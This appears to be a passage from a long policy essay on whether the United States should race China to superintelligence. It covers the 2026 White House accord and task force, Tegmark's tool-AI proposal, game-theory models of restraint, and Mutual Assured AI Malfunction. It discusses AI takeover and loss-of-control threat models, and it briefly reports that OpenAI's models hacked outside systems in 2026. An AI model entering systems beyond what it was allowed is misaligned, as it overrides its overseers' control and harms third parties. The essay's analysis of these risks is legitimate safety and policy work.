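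In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, expecting a yield of about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in it would not contribute. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists made this mistake despite having known equations and years of measurements, and the builders of the first superintelligence would have much less to work with.

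### What defenders of the comparison can reply

People who invoke the Manhattan Project can answer that most of these differences are irrelevant because their comparison is about urgency and security. None of them claims that building AGI is technically like building a bomb. Aschenbrenner has a defense contract in mind more than another Los Alamos. The commission's proposals concern contracts and priority for supplies, and the order on the Genesis Mission mentions "urgency and ambition". On this view, a government can organize around practical milestones, such as an AI system that does the work of a research engineer, even though nobody can define AGI as precisely as a chain reaction.

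That is a fair reply to the objection about the goal and a partial reply to the one about money. But it makes the evidence about the rival more important, because the urgency of the 1940s rested on a false belief about Germany. The Allies were right to worry at first, since they could not see what the Germans were doing and a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe. Their mistake was to attach no condition to the program, so it continued after the reason for the race had disappeared. Critics of the 2024 commission complained that it gave little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI. Its supporters can answer that waiting for proof might mean waiting too long. A sensible program could accept that answer and still review intelligence on the rival every few months, with an agreed rule for slowing down if the rival proved to be far behind, which would also allow more time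 for alignment.

The Manhattan Project's security record is also mixed. Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred researchers would be much easier to watch than the project's 130,000 workers. But the most damaging spies were scientists inside Los Alamos, where a small group had access to the most important secrets, and they spied mainly for political reasons. Better vetting might catch some people like them. Defenders can reasonably say that imperfect security is better than what the laboratories have now, and that delaying leaks by even a year would be valuable if the intelligence explosion lasts only that long.

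Defenders can also accept that an AI system might act by itself and see this as another reason for government control, since a state can order every laboratory to halt. This power helps if the people in charge receive clear warnings and are willing to act on them. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging example because it continued after documents found at Strasbourg in late 1944 indicated that Germany had no atomic bomb, and its secrecy meant that hardly anyone outside could ask why.

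### The forecast and events to December 2026

The sort of AI hacking that Aschenbrenner expected to alarm Washington has since happened. In 2026 OpenAI's models hacked outside systems, months after executives had dismissed internal safety warnings, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Basu summarized. Basu called this period the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The government responded by asking the companies to police themselves.

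On September 29, 2026, President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the one-page document as a set of voluntary safety commitments. The accord uses "super intelligence" in the administration's broad sense. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

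Five days later Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026). Aschenbrenner expected roughly this sort of people, intelligence chiefs and senior Pentagon officials, to take over. But the group's task is to coordinate federal policy, and it has no statutory authority, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

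The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day work period that ends in mid-February 2027. It commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, and one of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That puts something close to the alignment problem on the government's agenda.

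Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, argued that fixed rules would quickly become obsolete. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), he and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards can be nearly as strong as regulation because of the consequences under securities law. The Commerce Department also runs a voluntary review of new models, which it has used for the top systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Kupor said the president's instructions were to avoid holding up innovation and to keep America ahead, and he summed up the administration's position as "we need to win". Officials share the premise that America must lead, but they have not concluded that the state should build the technology.

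The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and announced a schedule. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
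| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls are supposed to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and keep them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls respond directly to the hacking incidents, but the five commitments remain voluntary, and none requires a company to stop training a model that fails an audit. The schedule also sets no date by which the auditors must finish.

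By early December 2026, the laboratories had not merged and the government had no project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still prove right, since he expected the project to be underway between late 2026 and 2028. He thought the laboratories might merge as "voluntarily" as they had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and the accord is a second set of such commitments. He could also compare the new task force to the Uranium Committee of 1939, which looked ineffective for two years before the real program began.

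That comparison would make the forecast hard to test, because a slow start and a fast one would both seem to confirm it. But his prediction is specific enough to judge by other signs: a merger or joint venture under government direction, trillions of dollars from Congress, and a core team working at a secure site. If none of these has appeared by the end of 2028, he will have been wrong. Until then, his plan for using a lead lacks the authority it needs, because neither the accord nor the task force gives anyone the power to halt every American laboratory.

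## The case that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose

Some critics would oppose a race to superintelligence even if Washington had full authority over every American laboratory, because they think racing would bring about the disasters its supporters want to prevent. Max Tegmark argues that nobody could control the winning system. Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of Oxford University, accept the main beliefs behind the race but argue that those beliefs are reasons not to start one.

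### A race with no winner

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), subtitled *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark responds to Amodei's plan for an entente. He calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either one reaches AGI, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expects that if the West scales up its AI quickly, China will do the same, and both will cut corners on safety.

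Tegmark's main premise is that people are closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it. Ten years earlier, he writes, most AI researchers thought something like GPT-4 was decades away. By 2024, forecasters on Metaculus predicted a weak form of AGI in 2027. But alignment had proved harder than many researchers expected. He complains that most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He compares this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with long-term memory, databases and other tools, and he thought research on controlling such combinations had hardly begun.

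Tegmark challenged readers who disagreed to publish an actual plan for controlling AGI. If a company claimed to have one but kept it from competitors, he would assume it was lying, since a company that lost the race would still want the winner's AGI to be under control. But a company could also have a commercial reason to keep an alignment method secret. RLHF, for example, made models safer and also helped make ChatGPT a success. Several readers replied with plans, and Tegmark told one that the plan contained no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk.

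As Tegmark points out, Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with him that superhuman AI could take over. They differ from him only in predicting that they will keep control of it. If methods like those Aschenbrenner describes work, one side could win the race.

### Tool AI under national standards

Tegmark wants countries to build "tool AI" instead, by which he means controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars and the AI work that had just won a Nobel Prize. He also counts the military AI of 2024, because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons. Companies could develop any tool that met national safety standards, and he thinks such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI.

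Under this plan, regulators would treat AGI like a drug they have not yet approved. Its developer would have to show, with numbers, that it was safe. Tegmark notes that jet engines fail less than once in a million hours of use, and that the accepted risk of a reactor meltdown is below one in a million per year. The rules would cover development as well as sale for a system that might escape control, as they do for biological research that could start a pandemic. Companies would have a strong incentive to solve alignment, because they could then make large profits from AGI. Tegmark thinks AGI would be worth the wait even if solving alignment took another couple of decades.

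Tegmark argues that the United States and China would each adopt standards without waiting for a treaty, because neither the US government nor the Chinese Communist Party would want a company in its own country to build something that could overthrow it. The two countries could then harmonize their rules and press others to follow. When a reader asked what the United States should do if China clearly refused to cooperate and raced ahead, Tegmark repeated that each country would hold back out of self-interest, but he did not say what to do if Chinese leaders misjudged that interest.

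Other readers objected to Tegmark's definition of "tool AI". People usually understand the term as a program that does nothing on its own, whereas his version could include an independent agent as long as someone could control it. Control is easy to show for AlphaFold, which does one narrow job, but much harder to show for a general assistant. One reader asked whether governments would have to ban OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that had just come out, since nobody could give a numerical guarantee for it. When another asked whether tool AI was really safer than other kinds, Tegmark replied that AI without such a guarantee would not meet the standards. He thought companies should have to prove their products safe, as they do in aviation and medicine. Requiring this proof before anyone builds AGI would give researchers more time to solve alignment, but only if governments enforced the rule on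 their own armed forces too.

### What the racers' own beliefs imply

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues from two premises in the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, understand this, and care above all about their own survival. The argument does not depend on showing that alignment is unlikely to succeed. If either premise is false, a state has much less reason to race.

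A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability. If progress were gradual, rivals would see the leader pulling ahead and could catch up, steal its methods or attack. The advantage must also be large enough to overcome nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to build a system that could provide this advantage would have to get past three barriers.

The first barrier is war, because a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might hold back if it thought it could still win the race, but a race that close would leave no time for safety work.

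The second is loss of control. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it, so if the premise is true, a failure of alignment would be as damaging as possible. It would also be more likely. To have a decisive advantage, the system would have to outmatch every other advanced AI system, which suggests that its abilities had grown extremely fast. Methods that controlled earlier systems might then stop working, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. A race would also draw people and computing power away from this work.

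The third barrier is the concentration of power at home, since the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies.

The risks compound because the barriers come one after another. If the chances were independent, a state with an 80% chance of getting past each barrier would have only about a 51% chance of getting past all three.

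The argument about speed is the hardest for Aschenbrenner to dismiss, because he relies on a fast intelligence explosion to explain why a lead of a year or two would decide a war. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They show that racing would be very risky on its supporters' assumptions, but a state could still choose to race if it thought letting its rival win was riskier.

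### When restraint pays

Katzke and Futerman compare these risks with game theory. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose a state scores the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 1 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. The average payoff from each choice is then:

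Restraint: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

Racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is better when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above one half. If both states believe it is, neither gains by starting to race. But if both expect a race, neither gains by stopping alone, so two states that would both prefer restraint can still end up racing.

If the 4 and the 3 are swapped, racing alone becomes the best outcome and mutual restraint the second best. Restraint is then worth 1 + 2*p* and racing 2 + 2*p*, so racing is ahead by one point whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 2, although mutual restraint would have given each 3. Trust alone does not help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

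Inspections can help in a trust dilemma by reassuring each side that the other is holding back. They can also help in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if they expose cheating early enough for the other side to respond, so that the cheater gets a payoff of 2 for a mutual race instead of 4 for racing alone.

The one-half threshold depends on the scores. In any trust dilemma, the threshold is *F* / (*F* + *G*), where *F* is what a state loses by restraining instead of racing when its rival races, and *G* is what it gains by restraining instead of racing when its rival restrains. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. *F* is therefore 1 and *G* is 8, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one ninth.

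Taken literally, this means a state should keep its promise even if it thinks there is an 85% chance that its rival is cheating, which few governments would do. The threshold is so low because restraint alone scores only slightly worse than a mutual race, even though in the argument a state fears being at its rival's mercy above almost everything else. If restraint alone scored −10, the threshold would rise to 58%.

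### How the odds of alignment change the game

Whether a state does better by racing alone than by mutual restraint depends partly on whether it could control what it built. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and is 90% confident of controlling it. It believes there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. Building the system therefore carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20% risk, so a government that cares about its survival builds it.

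Holding back becomes the safer choice if either number falls far enough. At 70% confidence, building carries a 30% risk, which exceeds the 20% chance of a Chinese project. At 90% confidence, a treaty that cut that chance to 5% would also make holding back safer.

A fuller calculation shows both effects. Suppose victory with a controlled superintelligence is worth 10, mutual restraint is worth 8, and loss of control and a rival's victory are both worth 0. If both sides race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Let *a* be the probability that the winner can control its system. Racing alone is worth 10*a*, racing against a rival is worth 5*a*, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0.

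| Chance of control (*a*) | Racing alone | Mutual racing | Restraint is better if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 14% |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 45% |
| 70% | 7 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 | Racing is always better |

Tegmark's suicide race is close to the top row. If nobody can control AGI, a state gains nothing by racing and doesn't need assurance that its rival will hold back. In the middle rows, the states are in a trust dilemma, and they need to trust each other more as alignment looks more likely to succeed. When the chance of success is above 80%, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Progress on alignment could therefore make a treaty harder to keep, even though it would make superintelligence safer.

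The 80% threshold is the value of mutual restraint divided by the value of victory. A government that thought restraint was worth only half as much as victory would want to race, even if its rival held back, at any chance of control above 50%. Each government would also act on its own estimate of that chance, whether or not the estimate was right. If American leaders put the chance of control at 90% and Chinese leaders put it at 50%, the Americans would race, and the Chinese would race because they expected the Americans to.

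Katzke and Futerman go further, writing that any "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both countries prefer not to develop superintelligence. In the table, a 10% chance of losing control is not enough to make mutual restraint the better outcome, but the table leaves out the other two dangers. If racing alone also carried a one-in-five chance of a disastrous war, its value in the last row would fall from 9 to 7.2, and mutual restraint would again be better. Their conclusion holds for a state that sees several serious dangers in racing, but not for one that is confident of avoiding them all.

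### Breakout and leaders who want to win

One reply from supporters of a race is Aschenbrenner's fear of breakout, in which a rival leaves an agreement and wins before anyone can respond. A faster intelligence explosion makes this danger worse in both a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a state that holds back alone stands to lose more, so it needs more confidence that its rival will hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors have less time to catch a cheater.

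National standards have a similar weakness. A reader of *The Hopium Wars* pointed out that a government could hold its companies to strict rules while secretly building AGI for its military. Tegmark would answer that no army wants a weapon it cannot control, but generals might believe they could control AGI. Some might also want to build it in a secure laboratory just to find out how dangerous it is. Warnings that AGI could be extremely powerful might then attract more money to the race.

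Another reader argued that restraint would become harder to enforce each year. If better hardware and algorithms kept making training cheaper, small data centers might be able to train a dangerous system within ten years, and eventually home computers might too. Governments that started by monitoring a few enormous sites would then have to search private homes. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban could last forever. It matters less if the aim is to gain ten years for alignment research, although the researchers would have to succeed before enforcement broke down.

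The game theory also assumes that leaders put their country's survival first. Compton, who had discussed with Oppenheimer the risk of igniting the atmosphere, said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. A ruler might take such a risk, because he would enjoy the power that came with victory while his citizens shared the danger. If he valued a controlled victory at 20 instead of 10, and mutual restraint still at 8, he would prefer racing alone to restraint whenever the chance of control was above 40%.

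Katzke and Futerman can reply that loss of control would also destroy the ruler's own power. That risk would deter a selfish ruler who thought it likely, but not one whose advisers told him their safety tests looked good. The argument also doesn't cover companies, which may race for customers even when their governments would both prefer to stop.

### Permanent dictatorship or loss of control

Many supporters of a democratic lead accept that people could lose control of superintelligence but think permanent authoritarian rule is more likely. A reader of *The Hopium Wars* wrote out how the two dangers are connected:

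P(permanent dictatorship) = P(control) × P(permanent dictatorship, given control)

A dictator can use a superintelligence to rule forever only if it obeys him. Suppose two people agree that if humans keep control, there is a 60% chance of a permanent dictatorship. One thinks humans have a 90% chance of keeping control, which makes the risk of dictatorship 54% and the risk of losing control 10%. The other thinks the chance is 20%, which makes the risk of dictatorship 12% and the risk of losing control 80%. They may have the same opinion of the Chinese government and still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about alignment.

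Tegmark answers that even someone who fears dictatorship more than extinction should not build a system that nobody can control. He wants the United States and China to keep improving AI they can control, with nuclear deterrence protecting each from the other. This argument is persuasive if China also holds back. If China goes ahead and has a reasonable chance of success, supporters of a race can say that American restraint only decides who the dictator will be. They would still need to show that an American victory makes permanent dictatorship much less likely, which Katzke and Futerman doubt.

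### What inspectors could check

Rivals who make an agreement need a way to check that each is keeping it. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why arms control is rare. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but a government will not let them see so much that they learn how to attack it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that arms control is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is not used throughout the economy.

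AI in general fails on both counts, and Katzke and Futerman do not expect a treaty to cover it. They think a treaty limited to superintelligence could work, because building it would require some of the world's largest data centers. Satellites could find these sites, and governments could track energy use and supply chains. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips would provide further evidence. To protect military secrets, each country could keep its largest training clusters away from the computers that run its military AI.

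Inspections would not have to be perfect. Suppose a state thinks there is an even chance that its rival is cheating, and inspectors would catch a cheater 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is restraining rises to:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83%

That would be enough for restraint in the earlier table's case where the chance of controlling superintelligence is 70% and the threshold is 78%. If inspectors caught only half of all cheaters, a clean report would raise the figure to 67%, below the threshold.

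The weakest part of the proposal is its claim that a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary AI development. The leading laboratories use the models they sell for research too, and Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to come from the same line of development. A treaty would probably have to limit the size of training runs and the use of AI in AI research. Inspectors would need access to records inside data centers to check either limit, because a data center's purpose is hard to tell from outside. A government might also hide a cluster in a factory that already used a lot of power. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that their plan would be harder to carry out if developers could train models across many smaller sites or needed far less computing power.

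The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data center that violated a moratorium. Katzke and Futerman expect an agreement to need little enforcement, because rational governments would have no reason to break it and the danger of war would deter the rest. This follows from their model, so it is only as reliable as the claim that both governments see racing as a losing choice.

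### Talks between the United States and China in 2026

By late 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments were discussing AI risks but had not agreed to limit development. At the UN Security Council on September 23, Amodei proposed that countries start with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

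China presented itself as the more cooperative side. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. During a visit to Washington in September, Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. This is weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own laboratories because, as Roytburg notes, Xi was also asking the United States to loosen its chip controls. At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of the new organization, warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to other countries. This objection would be a problem for any plan that uses access to chips to enforce safety rules, including O'Keefe's and Amodei's.

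Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York that same week for what China's commerce ministry called the countries' first dialogue on AI. On September 25 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed the agreement the next day in almost the same words, but referred to AI instead of superintelligence, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

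In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

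The channel could not verify a treaty, because each government would decide what to report. It might still affect the race by changing what leaders believe about alignment. If each side learned that the other's most advanced models had also escaped their developers' control, both might become less confident that superintelligence could be controlled and find mutual restraint more attractive. But a government that feared looking weak would have a reason to withhold such an alert.

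When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi repeated his call for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an interview afterward in which Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The agreement restricts how armed forces may use AI, but either country could honor it while building superintelligence as fast as possible.

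## Would a bid for a decisive lead provoke sabotage or war?

A country can also try to stop a rival from building superintelligence by attacking the project. Katzke and Futerman made war the first of their three barriers for this reason. If they are right, a large American lead could be more dangerous than a small one, because a rival with no hope of catching up has the most to gain from an attack.

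### Why a rival might attack first

Nuclear deterrence protects a weaker country because even a victorious attacker would lose too much. The United States might win an all-out war with China, but it would not risk a major city to do so. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the incentive for a first strike, partly by favoring weapons that could survive one. Aschenbrenner expects that a superintelligence could find submarines and shoot down nearly every missile, which would end the protection deterrence provides. A nuclear power that believed this would have to act before the system existed, because afterward it could no longer threaten to retaliate.

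Katzke and Futerman suggest that China might launch a limited attack on American data centers and chip factories by hacking them, bombing them with conventional weapons, or even using small nuclear weapons. China would be betting that the United States would limit its response because it also wants to avoid a nuclear war. A shorter version of their argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), describes China as facing a choice between military action and permanent subordination.

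A simple calculation shows how a cautious government could choose to attack. Suppose Chinese leaders consider American dominance and all-out war equally disastrous. Let *q* be the chance that the American project ends in disaster for China if nobody stops it, *s* the chance that an attack would stop it, and *w* the chance that an attack would lead to all-out war. Waiting carries a risk of *q*. The risk from attacking is:

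*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)*q*

If *q* is 50% and *s* is 80%, attacking is safer whenever the chance of all-out war is below 44%. If *q* is 10%, that threshold falls to 8%. The decision therefore depends heavily on how seriously the rival takes superintelligence.

The formula leaves out some less dangerous options, such as China stealing the model, negotiating, or building more nuclear weapons and hiding them better. Katzke and Futerman cite China's recent nuclear buildup as a reason to doubt its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But a larger arsenal would be harder to neutralize, so the buildup might make China less desperate to attack.

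Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about advanced AI in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war. Real leaders would risk their own cities, so the game is weak evidence of what they would do.

### Three ways to avoid an attack

Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if one of three conditions held. The first is that its nuclear-armed rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean. Then they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would not need to race either.

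A bid for a decisive lead would be hard to keep secret. China could watch for unusual electricity use, purchases of chips and the movements of well-known researchers. Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down the laboratories might hide their methods, but not their enormous data centers. Putting the work at a few secure sites would also make it easier to destroy in one attack. Good security itself raises the risk of an attack, because a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to bomb it.

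Under the third condition, China holds back because it thinks it can still win. A race that close would rule out the plan to gain a two-year lead and spend part of it on alignment.

These conditions cover every case only if a rival that understands superintelligence is also sure that coming second would be fatal. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) assumes instead that the second country still gains something, because it can adopt AGI after the first has built it. Governments that expect this may still race, but they have little reason to start a war over the result.

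Leaders' beliefs are also central to *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash. It examines what would push a state toward a preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summed up the study's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

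### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. Expecting this, no state would make the attempt.

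The rivals would start with the mildest measures and escalate only if those failed:

1. They spy on the project to learn how far it has come.
2. They sabotage it secretly, for example by corrupting its models or training runs.
3. They openly hack its data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. They attack the data centers physically.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that deterrence through the threat of sabotage is already the default, whether or not governments adopt it as a policy. A state that builds a superintelligence either controls it and can dominate everyone else, or loses control of it and endangers everyone else, so rivals have a reason to intervene in both cases. They object to an American Manhattan Project for the same reason, since it could succeed only if China did not intervene.

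MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate afterward. To keep small incidents from becoming a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell one another what would provoke each response. They also want data centers built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from data centers running chatbots.

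States have attacked rivals' technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. These cases show that governments will attack a dangerous technology, and that data centers are military targets. But none of the targets belonged to a country with a nuclear arsenal like China's or America's, so the cases are weak evidence about whether such an attack would stay limited.

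MAIM works best if AI projects remain easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants laboratories that even China's intelligence service could not penetrate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Better security would protect the lead from theft but leave China with fewer options short of war.

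### Could the threat of sabotage work?

To use the threat well, each country has to know what the other is doing. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that spies can count chips and data centers more easily than they can discover a better algorithm. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost much less to train than American competitors. Spies could also raise a false alarm, perhaps if they saw a country buy many chips for a national cloud service and thought it was building superintelligence.

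Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun an intelligence explosion. Spies would detect a real one 90% of the time, and would wrongly report one 10% of the time when nothing was happening. If they sound the alarm, the chance that they are right is:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

A government that attacked after every such warning would hit a harmless project about two times out of three. Arnold adds that each side might strike early because it feared the other was about to.

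Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want inspections and regular talks to reduce the confusion. Their reply answers the charge that MAIM created the problem, but it does not show that MAIM would be stable before those inspections exist, and governments have not yet agreed to any.

Critics also say that MAIM lacks a clear red line, a threshold that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at the point where a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts this would take months to years.

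Even with that much time, a rival might not notice when the threshold was crossed. AI already helps build its successors, and the shift to full automation could happen gradually and entirely inside a few companies. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague red line can still deter, as with cyberattacks on American infrastructure, where nobody has tested how destructive an attack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. But everyone would notice a power grid failure, while the point at which a company's last human researcher stopped making decisions might be visible only to its own staff.

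The number of possible targets is another difficulty. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, many with several sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading systems need data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. This makes them easy to find, but destroying one would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. The United States also has far more computing power than China and could move the work. China might have to hit many sites to gain a year, and an attack on that scale would be much harder to keep limited.

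Finally, the threat may be too weak to deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival destroy it. If so, a determined state may as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats would still slow such a state, make it spend money on defenses and steer it away from the riskiest methods, though this is a more modest benefit than preventing the race. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also doubts that sabotage would deter as reliably as nuclear weapons do.

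Some RAND researchers would rather make an attack less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the two countries restrain themselves, reassure each other and become more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who builds AGI first. If both countries expected to survive coming second, neither would need to attack the leader. This depends on whether a country can defend itself against superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner denies that it can.

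### Does talk of a race create one?

Calling AI a matter of national survival may make an attack more likely. Political scientists call it "securitization" when someone with authority declares an issue a threat to survival and the audience accepts the claim. People then tolerate measures they would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency powers or war. One criticism of Aschenbrenner, based on Nathan Sears's research, is that he presents China as the threat and the American nation as what needs protection. If leaders instead saw uncontrolled AI as a threat to all of humanity, as they came to see damage to the ozone layer, they would have more reason to cooperate.

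American writing about AI gives Chinese leaders some reason for alarm. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's call for democracies to use military superiority to reach an "eternal 1991". A Chinese Communist leader could easily take the phrase as a threat, since the Soviet Communist Party lost power that year.

In August 2026 a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. The options included attacks on data centers. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) recorded the report as a possible hazard and noted that critics called the idea reckless. The headline overstates the report, which recommended an exercise rather than strikes, but Chinese officials may not make that distinction.

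Supporters of a democratic lead answer that China was competing long before these essays appeared. Anthropic writes that the Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, hack foreign governments and strengthen its armed forces. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), from Georgetown University's CSET, describes a rapid push to bring AI into the Chinese military. A related study examined thousands of requests for proposals that the military published in 2023 and 2024.

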